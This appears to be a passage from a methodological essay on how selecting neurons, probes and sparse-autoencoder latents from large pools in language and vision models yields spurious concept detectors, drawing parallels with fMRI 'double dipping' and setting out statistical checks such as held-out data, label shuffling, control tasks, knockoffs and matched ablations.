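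Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. So in at least one case where the underlying units are known, compressing them into fewer neurons produced the polysemantic neurons that autoencoders are supposed to untangle.

### A larger dictionary is a larger pool

Moving from neurons to latents also gives the selector more candidates. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 coordinates, and the widest autoencoder that Kantamneni and colleagues used has about 300 times as many latents. A larger dictionary may contain a latent that fits the concept better than any in a smaller one. But even when no latent is related to the concept, the best of a million tends to look better by chance than the best of 16,000.

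The table gives the expected AUROC of the best latent on the selection set if no latent is related to a balanced label. It assumes that latents are independent and vary continuously, and it also counts latents that track the concept's absence.

| Labelled texts | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

With 1,024 texts, the wider dictionary makes little difference. With only 64, a latent that truly tracks the concept with an AUROC of 0.75 would probably lose to one that scored higher by chance, especially in the wider dictionary. A test set would show that the chosen latent's score was inflated, but the selector would already have discarded the right latent.

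Sparsity limits how many latents can separate the classes by chance. If 100 latents are active per token and the probe reads only the last token, 64 texts can activate at most 6,400 different latents, however wide the dictionary is. A latent that fires on just two of the 64 texts can't have an AUROC above 0.53. Averaging activations over a whole text weakens this protection because many more latents are then above zero.

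Existing comparisons of width don't separate the effect of better latents from the effect of giving the selector more candidates to choose from. They would need a control in which the selector chooses from the same number of candidates at each width, or in which the labels are shuffled.

A wide dictionary also has more latents that respond to accidental properties of the data. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' data sets, the task was to recognise headlines from the Obama administration. The best latent they found had an AUROC of 0.782, but it fires on strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation. With 1,024 training texts, the best of 131,000 latents would reach only about 0.58 by chance, so the association is probably real. Most likely, the headlines from those years differ in some detail of content or format, and one of the many latents responds to it.

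## How selection produces structure that is not there

Every selector, including the mean difference, HSIC and an L1-penalised probe, will rank some unit first even if no unit in the layer is related to the concept. Such a false result can come from chance, near-duplicate units, badly chosen negative examples, or a habit of reading only the strongest activations. The cause matters because more data removes chance results but does not correct for bad negative examples.

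### The best of many unrelated neurons

Take a layer of 8,192 independent neurons that have nothing to do with the concept, and n labelled tokens, half of which have the concept. For any one neuron, the sample correlation r with the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so r√n behaves like a standard normal variable. Such a variable falls outside ±3.84 with probability 1/8,192. On average, then, one neuron in the layer exceeds 3.84 in size, and the expected value of the largest is slightly higher:

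largest |r| ≈ 4.0/√n

To turn this into an accuracy, put a threshold halfway between the neuron's average activations with and without the concept. If activations follow a normal distribution within each group, both averages lie r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations from the threshold, so

accuracy = Φ(r/√(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For n = 50, r is 0.57 and the best neuron classifies about 75% of its own selection set correctly. For n = 200, r is 0.28 and the accuracy is 61%. On new tokens, the same neuron is right 50% of the time.

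The approximation runs slightly high in small samples. The table uses the exact distribution of r, and adds a search over all 524,288 neurons of the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied. (A probe that also tunes its threshold to the selection set would score somewhat higher than this.)

| Labelled tokens | Best of 8,192 neurons | Best of 524,288 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | r = 0.53, 73% correct | r = 0.63, 79% correct |
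| 200 | r = 0.28, 61% correct | r = 0.34, 64% correct |
| 1,000 | r = 0.13, 55% correct | r = 0.15, 56% correct |
| 10,000 | r = 0.04, 52% correct | r = 0.05, 52% correct |

Searching 64 times as many neurons raises the best correlation expected by chance by only about a fifth. Searching the whole model for each of 100 concepts gives 52 million neuron-concept pairs, but the best chance correlation among them would still be only 5.7/√n, where n is the number of labelled examples. The best chance correlation therefore depends far more on n than on the number of candidates.

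But n has to count independent examples. Suppose 10,000 tokens come from 100 documents, half of them French, and some neurons respond to a document's topic and so hardly vary within one. For those neurons the sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and the best of 8,192 would reach a correlation of nearly 0.4 with French by chance. Real neurons also correlate with one another, which lowers this maximum because a layer of 8,192 offers fewer independent chances than the calculation assumes.

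Choosing several neurons makes the problem worse. With 200 tokens, a probe on the five neurons with the largest |r| would classify about 72% of the selection set correctly, compared with 61% for the best neuron alone. Each of the five correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and the probe combines these correlations.

### Why a search needs a wider HSIC bound

The same reasoning applies to HSIC. With a linear kernel, the HSIC of a standardised unit is proportional to r², so the best of 8,192 unrelated neurons scores about 16 times as high as the average one. Trying several kernel widths and keeping the highest score adds another search.

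The error bound of Song and colleagues, 8√(log(2/δ)/n), covers only a set of variables fixed in advance. If each of N estimates has a 5% chance of missing its margin, then with thousands of estimates some will almost certainly miss, and the maximum tends to pick out the ones that missed upwards. To be 95% sure that all N estimates stay within their margins, each may fail with probability at most 0.05/N. This replaces the bound with

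8 √(log(2N/δ) / n)

For 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.15 for one fixed neuron, 0.29 for a search over 8,192 neurons, 0.37 for a search over all pairs and 0.53 for a search over all sets of five. Reducing the margin to 0.15 would take 3.4 times as many tokens for the search over single neurons and 12 times as many for sets of five. BAHSIC evaluates only about 82,000 sets in a layer of this size, but the data determine which ones, so N in the formula has to include every set that it could have evaluated on other data.

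The wider bound still doesn't guarantee that selection finds the best set of units. If every estimate is within ε of the true HSIC, the selected set's true HSIC is at most 2ε below that of the best set. But if two sets have nearly equal HSIC, the selected set can change from one sample to the next even when the bound holds.

### Selecting and judging on the same data

In 2009, neuroscientists argued about this problem, and their argument applies almost unchanged to neural networks. A brain scan measures tens or hundreds of thousands of small volumes called voxels. Researchers often used the same scans to pick the voxels that showed an effect and to measure the effect in those voxels. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*.

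They demonstrated it on scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. From one brain region, they kept every voxel whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001, using all of the scanning runs. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd runs and testing it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the person's task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

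When they chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%. So the voxels contained information about the objects, but all the apparent information about the task came from the selection.

The classifier here had a test set, so the same error is easy to make with neurons. In the earlier example of 8,192 unrelated neurons and 200 tokens, suppose we select the ten neurons with the largest |r| on all 200 tokens. We then split the tokens in half and weight each neuron by its mean difference on the first half. By my calculation, this probe classifies about 76% of the second half correctly. Cross-validating the probe does not correct this error if the neurons were selected before the split.

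In a second simulation, relevant to claims that a unit is specific to one concept, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B in the same data. The test should have reported a false difference in 5% of cases but did so in 20 out of 100, because the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to raise their activity in A. Likewise, if a researcher picks neurons by comparing French with English and then uses the same French tokens to compare French with Spanish, the neurons will look more specific to French than they are.

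*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey about the methods of 55 articles that correlated brain activity with traits such as anxiety. Researchers replied about 53 of the articles. In 28 of these, they had picked voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated ten people, each with a random trait score and 10,000 voxels of noise, and averaged the voxels that correlated positively with the trait at p < 0.01. The average correlated very strongly with the trait. Each voxel needed a correlation of about 0.7 or more to be selected, and averaging raised the correlation further because the part of each voxel's signal that matches the trait adds up while the rest cancels. Summing the activations of neurons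 selected this way has the same effect.

They also searched ten trading days of data on 3,315 stocks and found a set whose daily changes had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

Some researchers disputed Vul and colleagues' diagnosis. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict significance thresholds. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, thought that the argument was overstated and amounted to familiar points, such as the need to correct for multiple tests. Vul and colleagues had already answered part of this in their paper. Such a correction helps to decide whether an effect exists, but their complaint was about the size of the effect that researchers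 then report.

Neurons illustrate Yarkoni's point. With 50 tokens and a correction for 8,192 tests, a neuron needs a correlation of at least 0.59 to count as significant. A neuron whose true correlation is 0.40 passes only about 4% of the time, and when it does, its measured correlation is at least 0.59. Both sides can be right, because reusing the data leads the paper to report the inflated correlation, and the small sample makes the inflation large. This is mostly reassuring for studies of neurons, since with 10,000 independent tokens even the best of 8,192 unrelated neurons reaches a correlation of only 0.04. Double dipping is a serious problem for concepts with few examples and for concepts that belong to whole documents.

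Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of the 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They didn't conclude that these papers' main claims were false, because the distortion may be small and the main claim may not depend on that analysis.

### Choices that use the test set

Separating the selection set from the test set fixes the double dipping described above only if nobody uses test scores to make further choices. The layer is often chosen this way. When Gurnee and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they reported each model's highest test F1 across all layers.

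Suppose every layer's probe has a true accuracy of 70% and the test set has 1,000 examples. Each layer's measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of 32 layers would score 73.0% on average, and the best of six layers 71.8%. A 32-layer model would therefore look about a point better than a six-layer model, even though all their layers are equally accurate. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the probes are all tested on the same examples and tend to get the same ones wrong. Selecting the best layer hardly inflates the score when the test set is large, but with 200 examples the inflation would be more than twice as large as with 1,000.

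Reporting only the concepts that worked has a similar effect. Suppose someone selects a neuron for each of 100 concepts, all 100 neurons are chance winners, and each concept has its own clean test set of 100 positive and 100 negative texts. The test AUROCs will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the best will be about 0.60. Anyone who saw only that concept could not tell that its test score had also been selected, as the highest of 100. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging their scores over whole collections of concepts. They hand-picked the neurons in their case studies, though they say they found many others of the same kinds.

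Both effects are much smaller than those of double dipping, because the search covers only dozens or hundreds of candidates, each with a fair test score. They matter mostly for close comparisons, such as a claim that one model, layer or method beats another by one or two points.

### Near-duplicate neurons

An L1-penalised probe can mislead even when it selects a neuron that is truly related to the concept, because it may leave out others that are equally good. For example, neurons A and B might have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and, in a given sample, correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the label. To keep the algebra short, we can fit a linear regression instead of a logistic one, with all variables standardised, by minimising half the mean squared error plus λ(|w_A| + |w_B|).

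If only A is in the probe, its weight is 0.50 − λ. B stays out as long as its correlation with what A leaves unexplained is at most λ:

0.49 − 0.95 × (0.50 − λ) ≤ λ

This holds whenever λ is at least 0.30. For any λ between 0.30 and 0.50, the probe therefore gives A all the weight and B none, although B is almost as good. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 would give A a weight of 0.27 and B 0.21.

The order can reverse in another sample. With 1,000 tokens, the difference between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.009. Even if A really is better by 0.01, B will have the higher correlation in roughly one sample in eight, and the probe will then keep B and drop A. If the two are equally good, the probe will keep each about half the time, and in a cluster of 20 equally good neurons, it will keep each about one time in 20. Cavus and colleagues, who found that most hallucination neurons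 have close substitutes, point to this known weakness of the Lasso.

The apparent structure here is the sparsity. A probe that keeps ten neurons out of 348,160 seems to show that the network stores the concept in ten places, but the penalty would have produced a short list even if hundreds of neurons carried the same signal. A test set doesn't reveal the problem, because the probe really is accurate on new data. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the limitations of sparse probing, and note that finding all the important neurons would require removing the selected ones and searching again. Ranking by mean difference at least lists A and B next to each other, so a reader can see both.

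### The wrong negative examples

A selector finds whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and a large pool of units probably contains one for almost any difference between two sets of text. In the politician example, suppose a neuron fires on 95% of words in the category it responds to and on 1% of other words. Suppose also that 2% of random words belong to people's names and 1% are political. The table shows the F1 that three kinds of neuron would get as detectors of politicians' names, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

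| The neuron responds to | Negatives: random words | Negatives: other people's names | Negatives: political words that aren't names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any person's name | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Anything political | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Politicians' names only | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Using random words as negatives doesn't distinguish the three detectors, and each of the other two comparisons exposes only one of the false detectors. It's better to report a separate score for each comparison than to pool the negatives, because a pooled score depends on the proportion of each kind of negative.

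More data reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't reduce this problem. With a million politicians and a million random words, the person neuron would still have an F1 of 0.96, even on a new test set built the same way. The researcher has to think of the alternative explanation first and then collect examples of it. That is hard when the alternative is something like the full stops at the end of ChatGPT's answers, which nobody had thought to control for.

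Random negatives include some examples of every alternative, but too few to notice. For example, the neuron for paper titles also activated on section titles. Suppose its activation is 5 on both kinds of title and 0 on everything else. If section titles make up 0.15% of the negatives, its mean difference is 4.99, compared with 5 for a perfect detector. A histogram of the negatives, scaled to show proportions, would look like a single spike at zero. Gurnee and colleagues noticed the problem when they plotted raw counts from running text.

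### Reading only the strongest activations

After a selector picks a unit, researchers usually look at the text on which the unit is most active. This is a second selection, this time of tokens, and it can make a complicated unit look simple.

Suppose a neuron is active on 100,000 tokens in a corpus. Of these, 99,000 are in text about sport, with activations around 3, and 1,000 are in legal phrases, with activations around 5. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 20 strongest activations will then all be above about 6, which the sport group almost never reaches, so a reader who looks at the top 20 will see only legal phrases. The description "legal phrase neuron" would fit only 1% of the tokens that activate the neuron. Similarly, German words dominated the top of one compound-word neuron's list.

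In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a version of this in BERT, which they called an "interpretability illusion". Judging by the sentences that activated it most strongly, a neuron seemed to encode a single, simple concept, but the apparent concept changed when the sentences came from a different data set. The same happened with linear combinations of neurons, so the illusion wasn't specific to the neuron basis. They attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any one corpus covers.

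Geometry can make a meaningless direction look meaningful. Sentences with similar content tend to lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same edge of the cloud of sentences and resemble one another. A second corpus forms a cloud of a different shape, with different sentences at its edge, so the same direction gives a different list. Each list looks coherent, and a reader will readily find a name for it.

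*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its approach may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one specific next token, which are more likely to behave consistently, and it takes its examples from the Pile, a collection of many data sets. For each neuron it examined, the strongest examples came from at least two of these data sets. This is a reasonable response to the problem of narrow corpora, but the paper accepts that a neuron could still be most active in only one kind of text, and it leaves weaker activations to later work. A diverse corpus wouldn't have helped with the sport neuron above, because its strongest activations would have been on legal phrases in every data set that contained them.

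### Structure in untrained networks

These problems raise the question of what the same methods find in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found voxels that apparently responded to the emotions in the pictures, but they had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

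The paper repeats the exercise with BERT after replacing all its weights with random ones. It averages the activations over each of 300 film reviews, reduces them to principal components, and correlates every component in every layer with whether the review is positive. Some of the correlations are significant at p < 0.05. By chance, 5% should be, and according to the paper a standard correction should remove them. But a probe trained on the random network's layers also predicts the sentiment of reviews it wasn't trained on, and no correction for multiple tests removes that result.

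The probe works because a random network still passes on information about its input. Each word has its own random vector, and the random layers turn different vectors into different activations. The word "awful" therefore affects the activations in a consistent way, which a probe can learn to recognise.

This also applies to single neurons. Suppose a concept depends on one direction in an m-dimensional input that varies equally in all directions, and each neuron has random weights. The correlation between a neuron's weighted sum and the input's component along that direction is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's weights and the direction. Across neurons, this correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√m. The best of 8,192 random neurons therefore reaches about 4.0/√m, which is the earlier formula with the number of dimensions in place of the number of tokens.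 For m = 768, the width of BERT-base, the best correlation is 0.14, and a threshold on that neuron predicts the concept correctly about 55% of the time. Real embeddings vary mostly along far fewer directions. If the effective number is 50, the best neuron has a correlation of 0.53 and is right about 68% of the time.

Unlike in the earlier case, this correlation is real. The neuron will do just as well on new data, so a clean test set, however large, will confirm it. But the neuron is only the best of many random detectors, and nothing about it is the result of training.

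*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised copies to measure how much training adds. It uses dense probes on whole layers, so the results concern detection, not the choice of neurons.

| Task | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against 100 randomised copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Clearly better in every layer | No significant difference in any layer |
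| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better, especially in middle layers | Significantly better in middle layers only |
| Coordinates of places (Pythia 160M) | Clearly better from the embeddings onwards | Clearly better in the last layers |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probes used only 1,000 reviews and the trained network's advantage, though not significant, grew in the later layers. For the places, the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing these embeddings through random layers only reduced this to about 38%. Someone who probed a late layer and compared the result with guessing would therefore credit the network's layers with geographic information that was mostly already in its embeddings.

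Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked the same question about sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models were fully trained, some had their initial weights, and some had new random weights that matched the trained ones in size. In a control, every token received a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so the input held no consistent information about the text.

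For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the latent. The language model then used the description to judge whether the latent had been active on marked tokens in a set of examples. In the 6.9B model, the AUROCs of these judgements were similar for trained and random networks at every layer tested, while the control was close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations were often similar too. An accurate description of a latent is therefore not enough to show that the network learned the concept.

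Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it stayed low, which means that most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that fires only on the word "return" is easy to describe accurately, so the descriptions of these latents scored well even though the latents were simple.

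Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an autoencoder can find structure in a random network's activations. First, the input already has sparse structure, which a random matrix preserves. If an input vector is a sum of a few concept directions, x = Dz with a sparse z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse z. Second, random layers may add structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random MLP, an autoencoder could reconstruct the output with fewer active latents than it needed for the input. They leave open which reason matters more in language models.

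However, Anthropic had found that scores for descriptions did separate trained from random single-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks among their smaller models. Another study found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a fork, needn't be rare as most words are, so a random network may have no sparse structure to pass on. That would make language, the subject of most work on concept neurons, an unusually easy case for random networks.

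I think these results don't expose an error in claims about detection, because the random networks really do contain the information. A neuron in a random network that predicts French text on new data is a French detector, and someone who only wants to filter French text can use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes much the same point about parts of speech, where it treats the improvement over a random network as the quantity of interest. The mistake is to present decodability as evidence that the network computes the concept. Heap and colleagues also caution that autoencoders may capture much more in trained networks than in random ones, even though the average scores don't show it.

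The paper argues that most methodological fixes for these problems, such as limiting what a probe can learn, are themselves statistical controls that people have introduced separately for each method. This answers another objection, that better methods will solve the problems one by one. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That exemption covers much of sparse probing, which researchers often use to find neurons worth a closer look, but it stops applying once someone names the neuron.

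## Tests that separate a real unit from a selection effect

Each way that selection can mislead needs its own check. A unit that scored well by chance usually fails on new data, but a unit can pass that test even if its score comes from badly chosen negative examples or it is only the best detector in a random network.

### New data

The simplest check is to score the unit on data that played no part in choosing it. The split has to come before the first filter, and all the tokens of a document have to stay on the same side. Splitting also reduces statistical power. Yamada, Umezu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Post Selection Inference with Kernels* that selection and the final test each have fewer examples, and that a different split may pick different variables. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 8,192 has a true correlation of 0.25 with the concept, and the rest are unrelated to it.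 With 200 labelled tokens, this neuron has the highest sample correlation about one time in three. If half of the tokens are held out for testing, it ranks first in the selection half only about one time in twelve.

Two halves of a corpus share that corpus's quirks, so testing on a second corpus is stricter than testing on a held-out half. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 64 neurons in an image classifier. For each neuron, they searched about two million categories for a label that separated images that strongly activated the neuron from images that barely activated it. Every label classified more than 96% of these images correctly. They then downloaded new pictures for each label from Google Images and accepted the label if at least 80% of them activated the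 neuron. Only 20 labels passed. The label "plank, casserole" had been right for 99.8% of the original images, but its neuron responded to 3.75% of the new pictures of planks and casseroles and to 3.9% of the other pictures.

Dalal and colleagues kept a fifth of the new pictures for a final significance test, which 19 of the 20 labels passed. This is a sound design, but their criterion for activation was weaker than they describe. They write that an activation counted only if it reached 80% of the neuron's maximum. Under that rule, 91% of crosswalk pictures would have activated one neuron at 8.72 or more, which is impossible because its median activation on those pictures was 4.13. The percentages make sense if any activation above zero counted. One accepted neuron was active on 85% of the pictures for other labels, so it could have passed with almost any label.

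Later work has kept the procedure. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) used it to compare three ways of proposing labels, which yielded 20, 8 and 27 confirmed neurons. A significant difference on new data makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a neuron can pass this test and still be a poor detector. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), a neuron labeled "car" passed with p = 0.006, although it responded to 66% of the other pictures as well as all the target ones.

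### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels shows how good the best unit looks when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles y, repeats the whole selection and records the best score. After many shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a best score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The whole selection includes the filter, the choice of layer and the choice of kernel width. A common mistake is to pick the neuron first and then shuffle the labels for that neuron alone. With 200 tokens, the best of 8,192 neurons unrelated to the labels has a correlation of about 0.28 with them, and this test would give it a p-value below 0.0001.

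Using the maximum as the test statistic also accounts for correlations between units, since shuffling y leaves X unchanged. If the 8,192 neurons are independent, the best one needs a correlation of about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level. If they are so redundant that they behave like 100 independent neurons, 0.24 is enough. Shuffling gives the right threshold without an estimate of the redundancy. For HSIC, it helps to first divide each unit's score by its standard deviation across shuffles. Otherwise the units with the noisiest scores determine the maximum.

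The shuffle has to preserve whatever makes examples dependent on one another. If each label applies to a whole document, all examples from that document must still share a label after the shuffle. If French texts in the collection are longer than the others, shuffling only among texts of similar length prevents a length detector from being mistaken for a French detector. But this only rules out alternative explanations that the researcher has thought of.

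The number of shuffles also matters. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained 60 sparse probes and used 20 shuffles for each because refitting was slow. They report that 57 of the 60 remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which accepts the 57 smallest p-values if all of them are at most 0.05 × 57/60 = 0.0475. But with 20 shuffles, the formula above can't give a p-value below 1/21 = 0.0476, so none of the probes would pass. Twenty shuffles are too few to show that the signal is real, although most of the probes had such high AUROCs that it almost certainly is.

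### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks, which use the kind of random labels with which Antverg and Belinkov tested for memorisation. Each word keeps one random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a unit for one diagnosis.)

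As Cavus and colleagues note, probes can be highly accurate on such tasks. A probe on one neuron can memorise very little, but searching many neurons for the best one can still fit random labels by chance. If 50 equally common words have random labels and each of 8,192 neurons responds to a random half of the words, the best neuron will match about 39 of the 50 labels, or 78%. It will do just as well on a million new tokens of the same words, because the effective sample size is the number of distinct words, not tokens.

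A test set of words absent from the selection set would reveal that this neuron only recognizes specific words. The control task instead measures how much of the score such recognition could explain. It suits properties of single words, such as parts of speech, better than properties of whole passages. It can't show whether the network uses the information the probe detects.

### Correcting the p-value for selection

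Post-selection inference uses the same data to choose units and test them, and corrects the p-values for the selection. Yamada and Umezu's team developed hsicInf, a four-step method that does this for HSIC.

1. Divide the examples into blocks of five or ten, compute the unbiased HSIC within each block, and average the results for each unit. An average over many independent blocks is approximately normal.
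2. Select the k units with the highest averages.
3. Write the selection as a list of inequalities: each selected unit's score is at least as high as each unselected unit's score.
4. For each selected unit, find the range of scores that would have led to the same selection, holding fixed the part of the other scores that is independent of its own. Compute the p-value from a normal distribution cut off at the ends of this range.

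The fourth step is the conditioning step. In the simplest case, k is 1 and the scores are independent with equal standard errors. The winner would still have won with any score above the runner-up's, so

p = (1 − Φ(winner's score)) / (1 − Φ(runner-up's score))

with both scores in standard errors. Suppose the winner scores 4.2. Without the correction, p would be 0.00001. If the runner-up scored 4.0, the corrected p-value is 0.42, and if it scored 3.0, the p-value is 0.01. What counts is how far the winner is ahead.

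This can also miss real units. If two units score 10.0 and 9.9 and the rest score near zero, both are clearly related to the concept, but with k = 1 the top unit's p-value is 0.37. Selecting two units would avoid the problem, but the researcher must choose k before seeing the scores.

The method assumes that the block averages are normal with a known covariance matrix, but Yamada and colleagues estimated the matrix from a third of the data. On artificial data with 20 variables unrelated to the output, hsicInf gave too many false positives with small samples but came close to the intended 5% with large ones. A test without the correction did not come close even with large samples. hsicInf also found more of the relevant variables than data splitting, partly because it could use two thirds of the data for both steps, while splitting had one third for each.

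They then applied it to 5,820 course evaluations with 28 variables, looking for those related to how difficult students found the course. Six of the ten selected variables had p-values below 0.05. The correction accounts for the selection but not for testing ten variables, and correcting for that too would leave at most one variable significant.

This would be difficult to scale to a layer of 8,192 neurons. The covariance matrix has 33.6 million distinct entries, and a third of 10,000 tokens, grouped in blocks of ten, gives only 333 observations to estimate them from. The list of inequalities would also have to cover any filter or search over kernel widths. For most work on neurons, shuffling is simpler and needs fewer assumptions.

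### Knockoffs and NeuCEPT's guarantee

A shuffle test on the best score tests whether a search has found anything at all. Model-X knockoffs, a method by Candès and colleagues, instead limits the share of false entries in a list of units. It creates an artificial copy of every unit without using the labels. Swapping any unit with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all units and copies unchanged. A selector then scores originals and copies together, and W is a unit's score minus its copy's score.

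If a unit adds nothing about the label once the other units are known, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method keeps all units with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive value for which

(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below q. If 30 units lie above t and two lie below −t, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30 = 0.1, which is low enough for q = 0.1. The numerator is at least 1, so with q = 0.1 the method returns either no units or at least ten, and it can't confirm just one unit, such as a French neuron.

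A selection is "false" here if the unit adds nothing to what the other units already provide. Two near-duplicate units each add little beyond the other, so the method may miss both. To address this, Candès and colleagues grouped correlated variables and tested one representative of each group.

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, offer a "precision guarantee" for selecting a network's critical neurons. These are the smallest set of neurons in a layer whose activations, once known, make the rest of the layer irrelevant to the network's score for a class. Precision is one minus the false discovery rate, so the guarantee is the same one that knockoffs provide. It depends on knowing the joint distribution of the activations, which Vu and colleagues had to estimate. They cite tests by Candès and colleagues in which the guarantee usually held with rough estimates.

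Vu and colleagues set the guaranteed level between 0.9 and 0.98 for a small digit classifier, but between 0.4 and 0.8 for a network trained on photographs of animals and objects. At 0.4, more than half of the selected neurons may be false on average. They also combined 50 runs of the procedure to make the results more stable, but a guarantee for one run doesn't automatically hold for the combination.

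A more basic problem is that a network's output is a function of the whole layer, so almost any neuron with a non-zero effect on the class score adds some information about it. Nearly every neuron then counts as critical, and a selector can make almost no false discoveries. This problem doesn't apply to human labels, which aren't computed from the layer, so knockoffs would be more informative for concepts than for the class scores NeuCEPT applies them to.

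### Stability under resampling

A selector that returns different units whenever the data change slightly can't support a claim about particular units. The usual check is to draw new samples from the selection set, repeat the selection and measure the overlap. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection (2010) turns this into a selector. It runs the original selector on many random halves of the data and keeps the units chosen in at least a share π of the runs. If the selector picks q units per run out of d, the expected number of false selections is at most

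q² / ((2π − 1)d)

With q = 10, d = 8,192 and π = 0.75, the bound is 0.024. It assumes that all irrelevant units are equally likely to be picked, which is doubtful for neurons because some irrelevant ones correlate with relevant ones.

Stability selection can discard a whole cluster of equally good neurons, because near-duplicates split the selections between them and each one is picked too rarely to be kept. Counting how often the selector picks any member of the cluster solves this.

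Resamples overlap, so even pure noise looks somewhat stable. With 8,192 unrelated neurons, the best one in the full sample would be the best again in about 6% of bootstrap samples (samples of the same size drawn with replacement), compared with 0.01% for a neuron picked at random. A neuron that detects full stops will be perfectly stable if full stops separate the classes.

### Ablation and matched controls

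All the tests so far concern the relationship between activations and labels. Ablation tests whether the network's behaviour depends on the unit, as it did for the French context neuron. But changing almost any active unit will change the output somewhat, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of ablating other active units.

Control units should match the selected units in layer and number, and ablating them should change the residual stream by a similar amount. Suppose a selected neuron has an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 2, while a typical neuron in the layer has an activation of 0.2 and an output vector of length 1. Zeroing the first moves the residual stream by 10, and zeroing the second moves it by 0.2. Comparing their effects mainly shows that larger changes to the residual stream have larger effects.

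Another useful control is to ablate the unselected units that correlate most strongly with the selected ones. If this has the same effect, the selected units are not special, even if both sets matter more than random ones. The statistical test has to compare the selected units with the controls directly. For example, if ablating the selected set has a larger effect than ablating any of 99 control sets, the p-value is 0.01. Measuring the effect of the ablation on an unrelated task then shows whether the damage is specific to the concept.

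A failed ablation is harder to interpret, since near-duplicates may carry the same information.

### Checking a neuron's label

Selection can also find the right neuron but misname it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks names by generating new images from them. The method first drops image-network neurons whose strong activations don't stand out, meaning that the 99th percentile is less than ten times the median. For each remaining neuron, it crops the 20 most activating images to the region that the neuron responds to, clusters the crops and uses a vision-language model to pick labels for each cluster. An image generator then makes pictures of each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the neuron's activation is in the top 1% of its usual range.

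For one neuron, the method proposed the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 26% and 98%, so the first label was probably wrong, even though both came from strongly activating images.

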